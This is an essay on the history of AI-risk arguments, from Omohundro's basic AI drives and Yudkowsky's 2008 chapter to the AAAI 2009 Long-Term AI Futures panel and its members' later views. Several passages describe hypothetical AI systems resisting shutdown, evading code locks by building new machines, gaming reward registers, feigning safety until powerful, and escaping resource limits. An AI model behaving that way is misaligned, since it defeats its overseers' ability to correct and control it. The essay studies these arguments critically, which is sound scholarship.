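Improving its own program helps the robot in every later game. Designers might try to prevent this by locking the robot out of its code or by making it feel revulsion at changing that code. Omohundro expected a capable system to try to get around either barrier, for instance by building a second machine to run the improved program.

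He also discussed a way a goal can fail without any of this. If the designers tell the robot to maximise the number in the register that counts its wins, it can increase the number without playing chess. He thought they could avoid this by writing the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. That is sound advice, though hard to follow when the goal is more complicated than winning at chess.

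### Do real systems work like this?

The obvious objection is that chess programs play better than any human, yet none has ever tried to protect its power supply. A chess program searches only over moves on the board, so more computing power will never lead it to a plan that involves its plug. A system can be very good at a task without a model of the wider world or any goal that concerns it.

In Memphis, Omohundro said he thought that almost any *sufficiently powerful* system, including those under discussion at the conference, would become a goal-seeking system whose goals always justify the means as it learned and improved itself. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a Utrecht University blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, took him to be making a less conditional claim, that AIs of the kind we already have are such systems.

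Omohundro's reason comes from the economics of consistent choice. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without becoming better off. Other people can also exploit these preferences by offering you a series of bets that you accept one at a time but that together are certain to lose you money. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids this kind of exploitation only if it behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. Evolution and markets remove the irrational habits that a competitor is already exploiting. Omohundro argued that a self-improving machine would go further, because it could search its own design for every weakness that anyone might exploit in future.

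This answers only part of the objection. The theorem shows that a consistent agent acts as if it were maximising something, but doesn't specify what. A system might consistently prefer to answer its current question as accurately as possible within the next minute, regardless of what happens afterwards. Its preferences aren't circular, so nobody can exploit it that way, and it has nothing to gain from still running tomorrow. The argument also works only if the system cares about its future resources. A system that doesn't care about them has no reason to correct habits that waste them.

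In later versions of the argument, Omohundro pointed out that even insects protect themselves, although their actions are entirely pre-programmed. This is true, but evolution selected insects for survival, which nobody did with chess programs. He had a better reply in the abstract of a later keynote talk, on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems. He expected driverless vehicles, fast financial trading and military drones to push people into building systems that make their own decisions. If he is right, goal-directed machines will exist because people want them, even if other powerful systems never become goal-directed by themselves.

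Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summed up the case for self-protection by saying that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play while you are off, you should try to stay on. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to friends. When he first spoke about the problem, he had expected people to agree that it was an issue and start working out how to design safe systems, but members of some audiences stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him. The inference is simple, but critics can reasonably dispute its premise and how many real machines will satisfy it.

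Most of the people who developed the argument already took the danger seriously. EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* lists Shulman's 2010 follow-up on the drives and catastrophic risk. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, Bostrom defended a version called "instrumental convergence", the view that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. His paper came out in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012.

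### Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*

The Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008 and surveyed the participants there. That year Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky wrote two of its chapters, one on the cognitive biases that distort people's judgement of such risks and the other titled *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008).

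Yudkowsky (2006) had drafted the AI chapter by the end of August 2006, about two years before the conference. When he announced his two drafts on a mailing list, he called the one on AI the new standard introduction to Friendly AI. He thanked 13 people for their comments, including Bostrom, Hanson, Goertzel and Hibbard, so people who knew the subject had already read the chapter before it appeared under an academic imprint. Academic publication was a considerable step for a self-taught author, but one of the book's editors was a philosopher who shared his concern, so it is weak evidence of what other academics thought of the argument.

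Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the topic to cite as of January 2006. Four years later, Chalmers formed much the same impression of the academic literature.

#### The mistake of imagining a human

Yudkowsky thought the greatest danger of AI was that people would conclude too early that they understood it. They might do so partly because they predict other minds by imagining themselves in the same position. This works well with other humans because human brains are built in much the same way, and he used evolutionary biology to explain why they have to be. Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently. Only one individual in 1,024 (2 to the power of 10) will have all ten. Natural selection can't build a complex adaptation from genes that so rarely occur together, so the genes must become nearly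 universal first. People therefore differ in their details but share the same emotions and basic design.

A machine need not share any of this, and people find that hard to keep in mind. Yudkowsky described an experiment by Barrett and Keil whose participants said they believed that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once. But when they retold stories about God saving people from drowning, they described someone who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group read stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. They also made it humanlike, though less so than the first group had made God.

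His other example was the old science fiction magazine covers on which an insect-like alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist finds the woman attractive and forgets to ask whether a giant insect would. If you point this out, he might reply that an advanced alien would realise that soft skin is nicer and re-engineer itself to like it. But an alien that likes hard exoskeletons has no reason to want this change. The artist is again assuming that the alien shares his tastes, this time when it chooses what to like. People make the same mistake when they expect a powerful AI to notice that its goals are petty and replace them with better ones. Omohundro's argument for goal protection is a reason not to expect this.

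Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny circle inside a slightly larger one for all biological life, and the rest of the map contains nothing we have met. Two AI designs, he wrote, might be "less similar to one another than you are to a petunia". He concluded from this that we can't predict what an AI will do just from knowing that it is intelligent.

This argument rules out confidence that an AI would be kind or that it would be cruel. It is much less useful for judging how likely a bad outcome is, because engineers don't pick at random from all possible designs. They build things for human purposes and test them. Yudkowsky knew this and compared AI designers to civil engineers, who can't say whether an arbitrary structure will hold 30 tons but can design a bridge that will. He feared that AI researchers would work more like natural selection,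 accumulating algorithms that worked without understanding why. He didn't think this ignorance would be deadly in itself, as long as the researchers knew they were ignorant.

He also thought the word "intelligence" made people underestimate what was at stake, because they pictured an eccentric professor and concluded that intelligence was less powerful than money or a gun. But human intelligence produced both, and the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between an amoeba and a human.

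#### Getting the goal wrong

Yudkowsky distinguished two ways well-meaning people could build a harmful machine. One was *philosophical failure*, in which they choose the wrong target. He imagined programmers who, like the early communists, expected a political system to make people happier, and who built that system into an AI. With good methods of inference, the AI could discover that its programmers were wrong about astronomy. But it couldn't correct their politics in the same way if its goal were the political system itself rather than the happiness they expected from it.

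In a *technical failure*, the target is fine but the code does something else. Yudkowsky's example was a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it then classified all the remaining photographs correctly. But when the Pentagon tried it, it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might be apocryphal, but he thought such failures were a real problem in building and testing neural networks.

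Yudkowsky applied it to a proposal published in 2001 by Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist who later complained about the first Summit. Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and to treat it as their basic reward. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the learned category for smiling faces also included tiny pictures of smiles. While the machine is weak, it can only get its reward by pleasing people, and everything appears to work. Once it is superintelligent, the easiest way to get more of the reward might be to fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Tests done while the machine was too weak to do this would have missed the problem.

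Yudkowsky argued that even if a superintelligence knew what its programmers meant, it would not necessarily have the goal of doing it. Programmers have long joked about an instruction called "Do What I Mean", but no computer chip comes with one. Someone would have to write it, and it could go wrong too. If it told the machine to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code, the machine might rewrite their brains to make them satisfied.

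Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tank story did not hold for reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in general. In 2004 he had also replaced his 2001 proposal with one in which human expressions of agreement would correct how the machine recognized happiness. This is an improvement, because people could object to the smiley faces while the machine still responded to their objections. But it doesn't obviously solve the problem of a machine powerful enough to produce the expressions of agreement itself.

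### Machine ethics meets superintelligence

By the time these papers came out, other academics had been working for some years on how to make machines behave well. In *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) described a boom over the previous decade in work on machine ethics, also called robot ethics or machine morals. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist, and Colin Allen, a philosopher of cognitive science, wrote *Moral Machines* (Oxford University Press) about "artificial moral agents", machines whose decisions take ethics into account. They distinguished top-down approaches, in which designers turn an ethical theory such as utilitarianism into rules, from bottom-up ones, in which a machine picks up acceptable behaviour through learning or simulated evolution.

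This work was mostly about machines that people could expect soon. Wallach and Allen (2008), for example, blogged that October about a report that the Pentagon wanted software for teams of robots that could search buildings for people. But superintelligence did receive some attention. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, a paper submitted to the AAAI's symposium on machine ethics, Hibbard (2005) argued that intelligent machines threatened a long trend towards social equality, because that trend depended on people having roughly equal intelligence.

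The Singularity Institute's researchers took their case to this field in 2009 through the computing-and-philosophy conferences, where philosophers and computer scientists meet. At the European conference in Bellaterra, near Barcelona, on 2–4 July, Shulman gave a paper on arms control and intelligence explosions. The concern was that whoever was most willing to give up safety for speed might win an AI arms race. Stephen Rayhawk and four co-authors gave a paper on making AI forecasts less like storytelling and more like probability estimates. The Asia-Pacific conference was at the University of Tokyo on 1–2 October, ending the day before the New York Summit opened. Carson Reynolds and Alvaro Cassinelli edited its proceedings, which contain two papers, both by the same three visiting fellows of the institute.

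In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009), Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton conceded that the usual assumptions of machine ethics fit the near future well. They then explained why four of those assumptions might each fail for an agent with human-level or greater abilities.

| Usual assumption | What changes with a superintelligent agent |
|---|---|
| Humans design the agents, which can't alter their own architecture | It could rewrite its own goals, so designers must give it goals that it won't wish to replace |
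| Humans are more powerful, so they can induce the agents to cooperate | It could impose its preferences by force, so it must want the outcomes that people want for their own sake |
| Designers can test the agents in conditions close to those of actual use | Its knowledge, abilities and incentives change as it develops, so motives that looked harmless in tests may later cause a catastrophe |
| Design proceeds in small steps under human supervision | An intelligence explosion could leave it free to pursue whatever goals it has at that point |

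Testing can fail in the way Yudkowsky's smiley-face example describes. In the institute's 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues added a worse possibility. An unsafe AI might deliberately imitate a safe one until it was powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it and so prevent it from achieving its goals. If this is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good goals.

Shulman and his co-authors based their recommended design on a distinction from the AI researcher Gary Drescher. A *situation-action machine* follows rules that link particular circumstances to responses. Its goals are only implicit, so it handles new situations badly. A *choice machine* has an explicit utility function over outcomes and can work out what to do in circumstances that nobody foresaw. They argued that a superintelligent agent would need to be close to a choice machine and have values that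 fully reflected humanity's. This would be hard, partly because people can't tell by introspection what causes their moral intuitions.

This recommendation is hard to reconcile with Omohundro's argument, since a choice machine is the kind of system that would resist being switched off. If its values were slightly wrong, the flexibility that made it useful would also make it better at resisting correction. The three authors could answer that rules written for familiar circumstances would fail anyway once a superintelligence had changed those circumstances. Both designs are dangerous if the designers get them wrong, and the three-page paper was too short to settle which is worse.

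Their other Tokyo paper, *Which consequentialism?* (2009), was about the difficulty of choosing a machine's values. There are many consequentialist theories, which all judge actions by their results, and people's intuitions conflict about many of the choices a designer would have to make among them. A human who professes such a theory also differs from a machine built to follow it. The authors concluded that machine ethicists would have to draw on moral psychology as well as philosophy.

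These papers engaged with an existing academic subject, using its literature and terms. They are also very short, and they came from the institute's side. In its 2010 paper, the institute described a plan of "extending the Singularity Summits and similar academic networking" and of writing papers that would start research programmes elsewhere, since it was too small to do all the work itself. Its researchers returned to the European conference in Munich in 2010, where Joshua Fox and Shulman argued that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. Their place in the proceedings shows that the conferences were willing to hear them, but not whether the philosophers who heard them agreed.

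### Oxford in 2011 and 2012

The Future of Humanity Institute held a meeting on machine intelligence in Oxford in January 2011 and again surveyed the attendees. In December 2012 the AGI conference moved to Oxford, where the institute and Kurzweil sponsored it, and a companion meeting covered the impacts of AGI. The philosopher Vincent Müller edited a journal volume on the impacts and risks of AGI.

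Omohundro was among its authors, and he used his chess robot example again. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), an extract on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, still presents the drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. In 2008 he had ten minutes at a workshop in Memphis, but by the end of 2012 there had been a whole meeting about the dangers at Oxford. The organisers still kept it separate from the main conference on how to build the machines, and the host was an institute that already considered the risk important.

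### *Singularity Hypotheses* and its critics

*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), from the academic publisher Springer, brought together believers and sceptics. James Moor, one of its four editors, was a philosopher who had written on machine ethics. On the book's website, Eden and colleagues said they wanted to turn the singularity hypothesis into "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture" and to investigate its likely consequences, including existential risks.

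Researchers and associates of MIRI wrote four of the 20 chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses*, according to the institute's *"Singularity Hypotheses" Published* (2013). Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon reviewed the evidence for three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that an intelligence explosion would then quite probably produce something far more capable, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value. In *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2011) continued the argument made in Tokyo. One proposed solution was to give an AI goals that matched our own before it became too powerful to control, but they warned that human values are difficult to specify.

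A separate part, headed "Skepticism", contained six chapters. The physicist Theodore Modis called his "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", and Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors argued that belief in the Singularity is "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith rather than reason. The editors also included the interim report of the AAAI's panel on long-term AI in this part.

More unusually, *The Singularity Hypothesis* printed comments from named critics directly after some chapters. The table of contents on the website of Eric Steinhart, one of the book's editors, shows Robin Hanson responding to Muehlhauser and Salamon, William Rapaport to Itamar Arel, and the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman to Jürgen Schmidhuber. Not all of these critics were outsiders, since Hanson had been writing about machine intelligence since the 1990s and had spoken at a Summit.

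Marcus Hutter, a professor at the Australian National University, wrote in March 2013 that the singularity had "finally" become a scientifically acceptable topic. He wrote this in an endorsement on the publisher's page for Eden and colleagues' volume, and endorsements exist to sell books. Hutter also helped to steer the AGI conferences, so he was hardly a neutral observer. But Nazaretyan (2014) reviewed the volume in *Minds and Machines*, so a philosophy journal's editors at least considered it worth assessing.

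Of the comments, Colin Allen's reply to Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012) tells us most about how machine ethics received the worry. Allen agreed that designers can choose the wrong target, or wrongly assume that a system will work outside the conditions in which they tested it. But he thought this was about as useful as advising a stockbroker's client to buy low and sell high. He remembered hearing the tank story more than 25 years earlier.

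Allen's more substantial objection was that engineers modify inherited designs through cycles of testing and refinement, rather than starting with only a target in mind. Yudkowsky had asked readers to flash forward to a time when the AI is superhumanly intelligent, without explaining how it got there. Allen thought the route mattered a great deal, because the dangers might be quite different if superhuman AI developed out of driverless cars rather than military robots, or if it reasoned from explicit principles instead of learning from experience.

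This is a fair criticism of the chapter, which gives an engineer very little to work with. It doesn't refute the central warning, because a system that behaves well while it is weak could behave badly once it is powerful, whichever approach its designers took. Allen also didn't claim that the danger was unreal. He wrote that our understanding of how to build intelligent machines is poor and that we have only the vaguest ideas about how to improve it. Yudkowsky could have accepted both points.

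Allen also complained that Yudkowsky cited nothing published after 2004, although many books and articles had appeared since, some with specific designs for well-behaved autonomous systems. He wanted to know whether Yudkowsky thought any of them were on the right track. The chapter reuses the opening, the tank story and the passage on "Do What I Mean" from the August 2006 draft, which predates *Moral Machines* by more than two years.

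## The AI profession's own inquiry of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the AAAI, asked AI researchers whether AI could be dangerous. He chose people known for their technical work rather than for worrying about AI. His Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures spent about a year considering questions that included whether people might lose control of intelligent machines.

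### Why Horvitz set it up

Horvitz explained his reasons in the New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He felt that AI researchers would eventually have to make some sort of statement, "given the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He thought that technologists had begun to replace religion in the previous five to eight years, and that their ideas resembled the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will suddenly carry the faithful up to heaven.

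So outsiders did get the profession's attention, though Horvitz's wish to answer them does not mean that he agreed with them. He did not mention the Summits. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, noted that some panellists sensed urgency among non-experts (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). Their examples were Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name. The Summits, which Kurzweil helped to found, may have added to this urgency, but the book surely reached far more people than a conference with several hundred seats.

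The panel's official task was more open than Horvitz's remark about the Rapture might suggest. AAAI's published description cited Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the singularity. AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines, and to separate the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties. It also asked the members to consider research guidelines and policies that might constrain what autonomous systems do.

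### Who took part

AAAI listed 25 panel members, including the two chairs. Among them were Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Barbara Grosz of Harvard, Andrew Ng of Stanford and Sebastian Thrun, who had spoken at the first Summit. Nobody came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. Wallach and Allen (2009) noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel had nobody from machine ethics either, although ethics was one of its subjects.

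The panel is useful evidence of what established AI researchers thought, since its members had no prior commitment to the worry that AI was dangerous. But they had made their careers in the field they were judging, and nobody who had published the case for danger was there to defend it.

The members split into three groups. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the group on the pace of progress and on control. Milind Tambe's group covered potentially disruptive advances, a topic renamed "shorter-term challenges" in the interim report, and David Waltz's covered ethical and legal questions. After several months of email and phone calls, members met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009. Those dates come from the caption of AAAI's group photograph, which shows 19 of the 25 members, but The New York Times gave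 the date as 25 February.

On 15 July, Horvitz and Selman moderated an hour-long session on the study at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. The programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists six members as presenters, including Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester, who had chaired the group that discussed loss of control.

### What the panel concluded

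Horvitz and Selman published the interim report in August 2009. They described "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", as well as about a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. McAllester's group suggested telling people outside the field that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to turn attention to nearer problems that people could act on.

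But the panel's members also generally felt that it would be valuable to find better ways to understand and verify the range of things a complex computer system might do, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some, though apparently not all, wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a clearer account of the forms it might take. Horvitz and Selman expected technical work on this to show how likely each form was and what risks it carried. Critics who circulated the passage online quoted the parts about scepticism and outreach but left out the sentences about research between them.

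Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is very unlikely could still want research on verification, which means showing beforehand that a system's behaviour will stay within certain limits. They might want such checks on software that recommends medical treatment or selects targets for weapons.

The request for a definition is more awkward, because if the members weren't sure what would count as an intelligence explosion, it is hard to see how they could confidently reassure the public that one was unlikely. They might have answered that every version they had thought of seemed unlikely, but Horvitz and Selman described only one, essentially Good's, in a single clause, and did not say why it was unlikely. Nor did they give any probabilities or estimate when human-level AI might arrive, although AAAI had asked the panel to consider the timing of AI successes.

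They also blamed popular novels and films for feeding the fear of catastrophe. By then Omohundro had argued, in the proceedings of a conference that AAAI sponsored, that a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off. Members may have discussed his argument, since they reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but the interim report contains no reply to it.

The other two groups made more specific proposals. Tambe's group wanted AI methods that protect people's privacy, and systems that could explain their reasoning and smoothly hand control back to a person. It also worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that spends a long time learning about its victims and then acts in secret. As far as the chairs knew, nobody had yet done this. Waltz's group asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did something costly and unforeseen, and how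 it would affect people to live with machines that appear to care about them but feel nothing.

### The comparison with 1975

The choice of Asilomar was partly symbolic. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Horvitz and Selman hoped their report would be as crisp and digestible as the biologists', but they insisted that the symbolism went no further. The biologists had only recently learned to modify genetic material, their field was moving fast, and they met during a moratorium on the research. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

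This is the closest thing to an argument for calm in the interim report. It is a reasonable argument against declaring an emergency in 2009, but it depends on progress staying slow. It gives no reason to think people could control a superintelligence if someone built one.

Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, gave a different reason for acting early. He told the New York Times that scientists should talk to the public before the two sides become entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food.

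Readers of that newspaper would have got a different impression of the panel. The article opened with scientists who were alarmed by advances in their field and were debating limits on research that might lead to loss of human control. Horvitz mentioned that some research might be done in a high-security laboratory. Further down, the reporter noted that the researchers generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences and were more concerned about crime, jobs and robots that can kill without a human decision.

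Mitchell told the newspaper that he had gone into the meeting very optimistic, believing that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and had come out wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of personal data that organisations collect. The issue he singled out was privacy, so his change of mind was not a conversion to Joy's view.

### The missing rationale

Critics soon pointed out that the panel had proposed "sharing the rationale" for scientists' comfort but had not published one. One of them emailed McAllester to ask about progress. He replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades. He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen."

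McAllester had already said much the same to a colleague, the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow. In a 2009 blog post called *The Singularity*, Fortnow reported that McAllester would not commit to a date but thought the event could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that the chain reaction, which is Good's mechanism under another name, would come later. Fortnow disagreed because he believed that people think in ways computers never can.

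So the chair of the group that reported scepticism was not himself sceptical about the intelligence explosion. His answer shows that the word "overall" hid real disagreement, but it doesn't provide the missing rationale. He wasn't siding with those warning about AI, though, because he was trying to bring the chain reaction about. In a radio interview, Horvitz said that expecting a virtual receptionist to lead to a machine that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But he would not call the singularity ridiculous, and admitted to mixed feelings.

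A final report might have given the full explanation, but the 2012 reprint of Horvitz and Selman's report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, still describes the final version as not yet issued. In a comment printed with it, the AI researcher Itamar Arel said he thought the panel's conclusions reflected the field's disappointment at having had no breakthrough. He thought one might come fairly soon, perhaps with help from neuroscience, and gave deep learning (training artificial neural networks with many layers) as an example of a promising approach. He warned that dismissing the more dramatic scenarios might turn out to be a "historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge, who also commented, was milder and agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important.

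### Selman's account of what changed

By August 2013 the subject could draw a large audience at IJCAI, held that year in Beijing. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, chaired a panel on what would happen if AI succeeded. Bryson (2013), one of the speakers, recalls in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* that she had wondered whether anyone would come on a Friday afternoon, but that the audience was larger than for many of the main lectures. The panellists argued over whether humanity ever faces existential threats. Thrun was again among the speakers, and Bryson remembered him as "extremely optimistic".

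At a conference on AI safety in January 2015, Selman described a wider change of opinion. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), he spoke alongside Bostrom and Elon Musk in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. He and Horvitz helped organise the conference, and at least four other members of the 2009 panel attended.

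In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. Its members had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, "too alarmist" and perhaps over-hyped. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

Selman's main reason was that machine perception had begun to work. For half a century, researchers had developed methods for reasoning, searching and planning on the assumption that some other source would supply information about the machine's surroundings, but usually nothing could. Even Stanley, the car Thrun had shown at the first Summit, drove "blind" in Selman's view. Once machines began to see and hear, researchers could connect perception to these older methods, and he expected the combination to bring a major change.

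He also credited deep learning. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but it had needed far more data and computers several orders of magnitude more powerful. Selman admitted that the field had not predicted its success and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. In hindsight, this weakens the panel's case for calm, because its members had relied on their sense of how fast AI was moving, and experts like them had not foreseen the advance that changed the pace.

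Selman's phrase "a good fraction" calls for caution, because he did not quantify it, only surveys could check it, and he was addressing a conference about the risks. Still, he was describing his own panel's mistake, or at least its change of mind, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. His explanation suggests that conferences had little to do with the change. The argument for an intelligence explosion was decades old and the panel had reviewed it, but on his account many researchers took it more seriously only when their own machines improved.

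Selman returned to the comparison with 1975. The difference he now saw was that nobody knew what action to take, whereas in 2009 it had been that AI wasn't moving fast enough to require urgent action. The biologists could physically contain their experiments and ban the most dangerous ones. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, either by proving limits on their behaviour or by having separate AI modules monitor them. In 2009 the panel had recommended research on the first approach, verification.

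### Later views of the other members

To continue work the panel had left unfinished, Horvitz created the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford, which would commission a new assessment every five years. In 2009 the panel had proposed to tell people that loss of control was unlikely, but in *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) included it among 18 topics for researchers to study and asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what people could do beforehand. He still expected delays in putting useful AI to work to outweigh the concerns that some people had raised, and wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted".

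Grosz (2015), who chaired the study's standing committee, summarised the old panel's findings for IJCAI in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. She referred to differences of opinion within the field about loss of control, whereas Horvitz and Selman had reported overall scepticism. She also gave deep learning as an example of a technical surprise, though the 2009 report never mentions it. Her summary fits McAllester's dissent better than the original report does, but hindsight may have influenced it.

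Another member, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, came closer to supplying the definition that some of the panel had wanted. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, argued that one would not happen by accident. A system would have to go through four steps, over and over:

1. It does experiments, because reasoning alone rarely produces new knowledge about the world.
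2. It discovers simplifying structures in problems. Most interesting problems become exponentially harder to solve as they get larger, and only a structure of this kind offers a way round that.
3. It uses these discoveries to design new computers and algorithms.
4. It gives the new systems resources and the freedom to repeat the process.

Dietterich saw no danger of a chain reaction in the first three steps and knew of no system that had taken the fourth, but he thought no one could rule out an explosion if systems took that step often enough. He proposed limiting the resources an automated designer could pass on, which he considered easy because engineers limit resources whenever they test something new. His analysis is much more useful than the panel's single clause, though he seems too confident in the remedy. If Omohundro was right, a capable system with goals of its own would have a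 reason to get around the limits, a problem engineers don't have to plan for when they test ordinary devices.

In January 2017 Selman returned to Asilomar for another conference. Sam Harris's *Superintelligence* (2017) lists him on a panel with Chalmers, Bostrom and Kurzweil. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) as a past president of AAAI. On the institute's profile page for him, *Bart Selman*, he wrote that since nobody can fully understand AI's future path, researchers need to devote resources to guarding against "potential existential risks".

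That May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) printed it in full. At least five of the 25 panellists signed it: Horvitz, Selman, McAllester, Sheila McIlraith and Michael Wellman. Their signatures are the clearest evidence that any of the panel came to agree that the danger deserved serious attention, although signing did not commit them to any estimate of its probability. McAllester had expected the chain reaction all along, so he can only have changed his mind about the danger. The other panellists' failure to sign is weak evidence that they disagreed, because people decline to sign statements for many reasons.

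Horvitz has remained hopeful about AI while growing more worried about how little people understand it. In *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024), he wrote that neural networks were gaining capabilities faster than scientists were coming to understand the principles behind them. In February 2026 he told a Stanford audience that AI would change the "trajectory of human existence" (The Stanford Daily, *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence*, 2026). He also predicted breakthroughs against Alzheimer's disease, and one student welcomed the talk as a change from Silicon Valley's alarmism.

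But Horvitz also warned, with Robert West of the Swiss technical university EPFL, that AI was outpacing people's understanding of how it works, at a time when AI systems were designing and refining other AI systems. TechRadar reported their warning in *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*.

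## How David Chalmers and other academics came to the subject

Selman thought that AI researchers changed their minds because AI improved. Academics who took up the subject individually tend to remember other causes, such as a novel, a website or a conversation in a taxi. Their recollections are often the only record of why they became interested. But academics who heard a talk on the singularity and soon forgot it have no reason to write about it, so the recollections come only from those who became interested.

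David Chalmers gave the fullest account of coming to the subject. Danaylov (2012), in *Philosopher David Chalmers*, introduced him as one of the world's best-known philosophers of mind. His reputation rests largely on what he called the "hard problem" of consciousness, the problem of explaining why the brain's physical activity comes with any experience at all. In 2009 he directed the Centre for Consciousness at the Australian National University (ANU). His standing made him a valuable speaker for the Singularity Summit, and that July KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) named him alongside Kurzweil.

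### From Hofstadter's laboratory to the Summit

Chalmers began thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. In a 2012 reply to commentaries on his article, he recalled feeling that he had thought of the idea himself, but suspected that this was wrong because he had certainly come across Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which discusses it. Recollections in general can mislead in this way, since people may remember having a thought much better than they remember where they got it.

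In 1996 Chalmers argued vigorously for the possibility on the Australian television programme *Lateline*, in a discussion with the AI researchers Rod Brooks and Doug Lenat. A year later he found Yudkowsky's website, where he first saw the word "singularity" and a more dramatic version of the idea. Yudkowsky had reasoned in 1996 that if computing speed doubles with every two years of work, machines that do that work will need two years for the first doubling, one year for the second, six months for the third, and so on. These periods add up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite if the laws of physics allowed it. Chalmers loved the thought that all of human history might converge on a single point, and was a little disappointed that later discussions made less of it.

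So Chalmers had known the idea for well over a decade before the Summit's organisers invited him, and had defended it on television. In his 2010 article, he wrote that the invitation "spurred" him to think further. Two years later he said, more mildly, that he had always considered the topic important and was pleased to have a chance to develop his ideas.

Chalmers credits an invitation to speak at the Singularity Institute's conference with prompting the article, though an invitation from a philosophy department could have done so just as well. He might have written it without any invitation, but he had already had more than ten years to do so. When he posted a draft online in the spring of 2010, he described himself as still an amateur on these topics and said he had largely avoided writing about personal identity, one of the article's subjects, because it confused him too much. An established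 philosopher with these doubts could easily have put the subject off for another decade.

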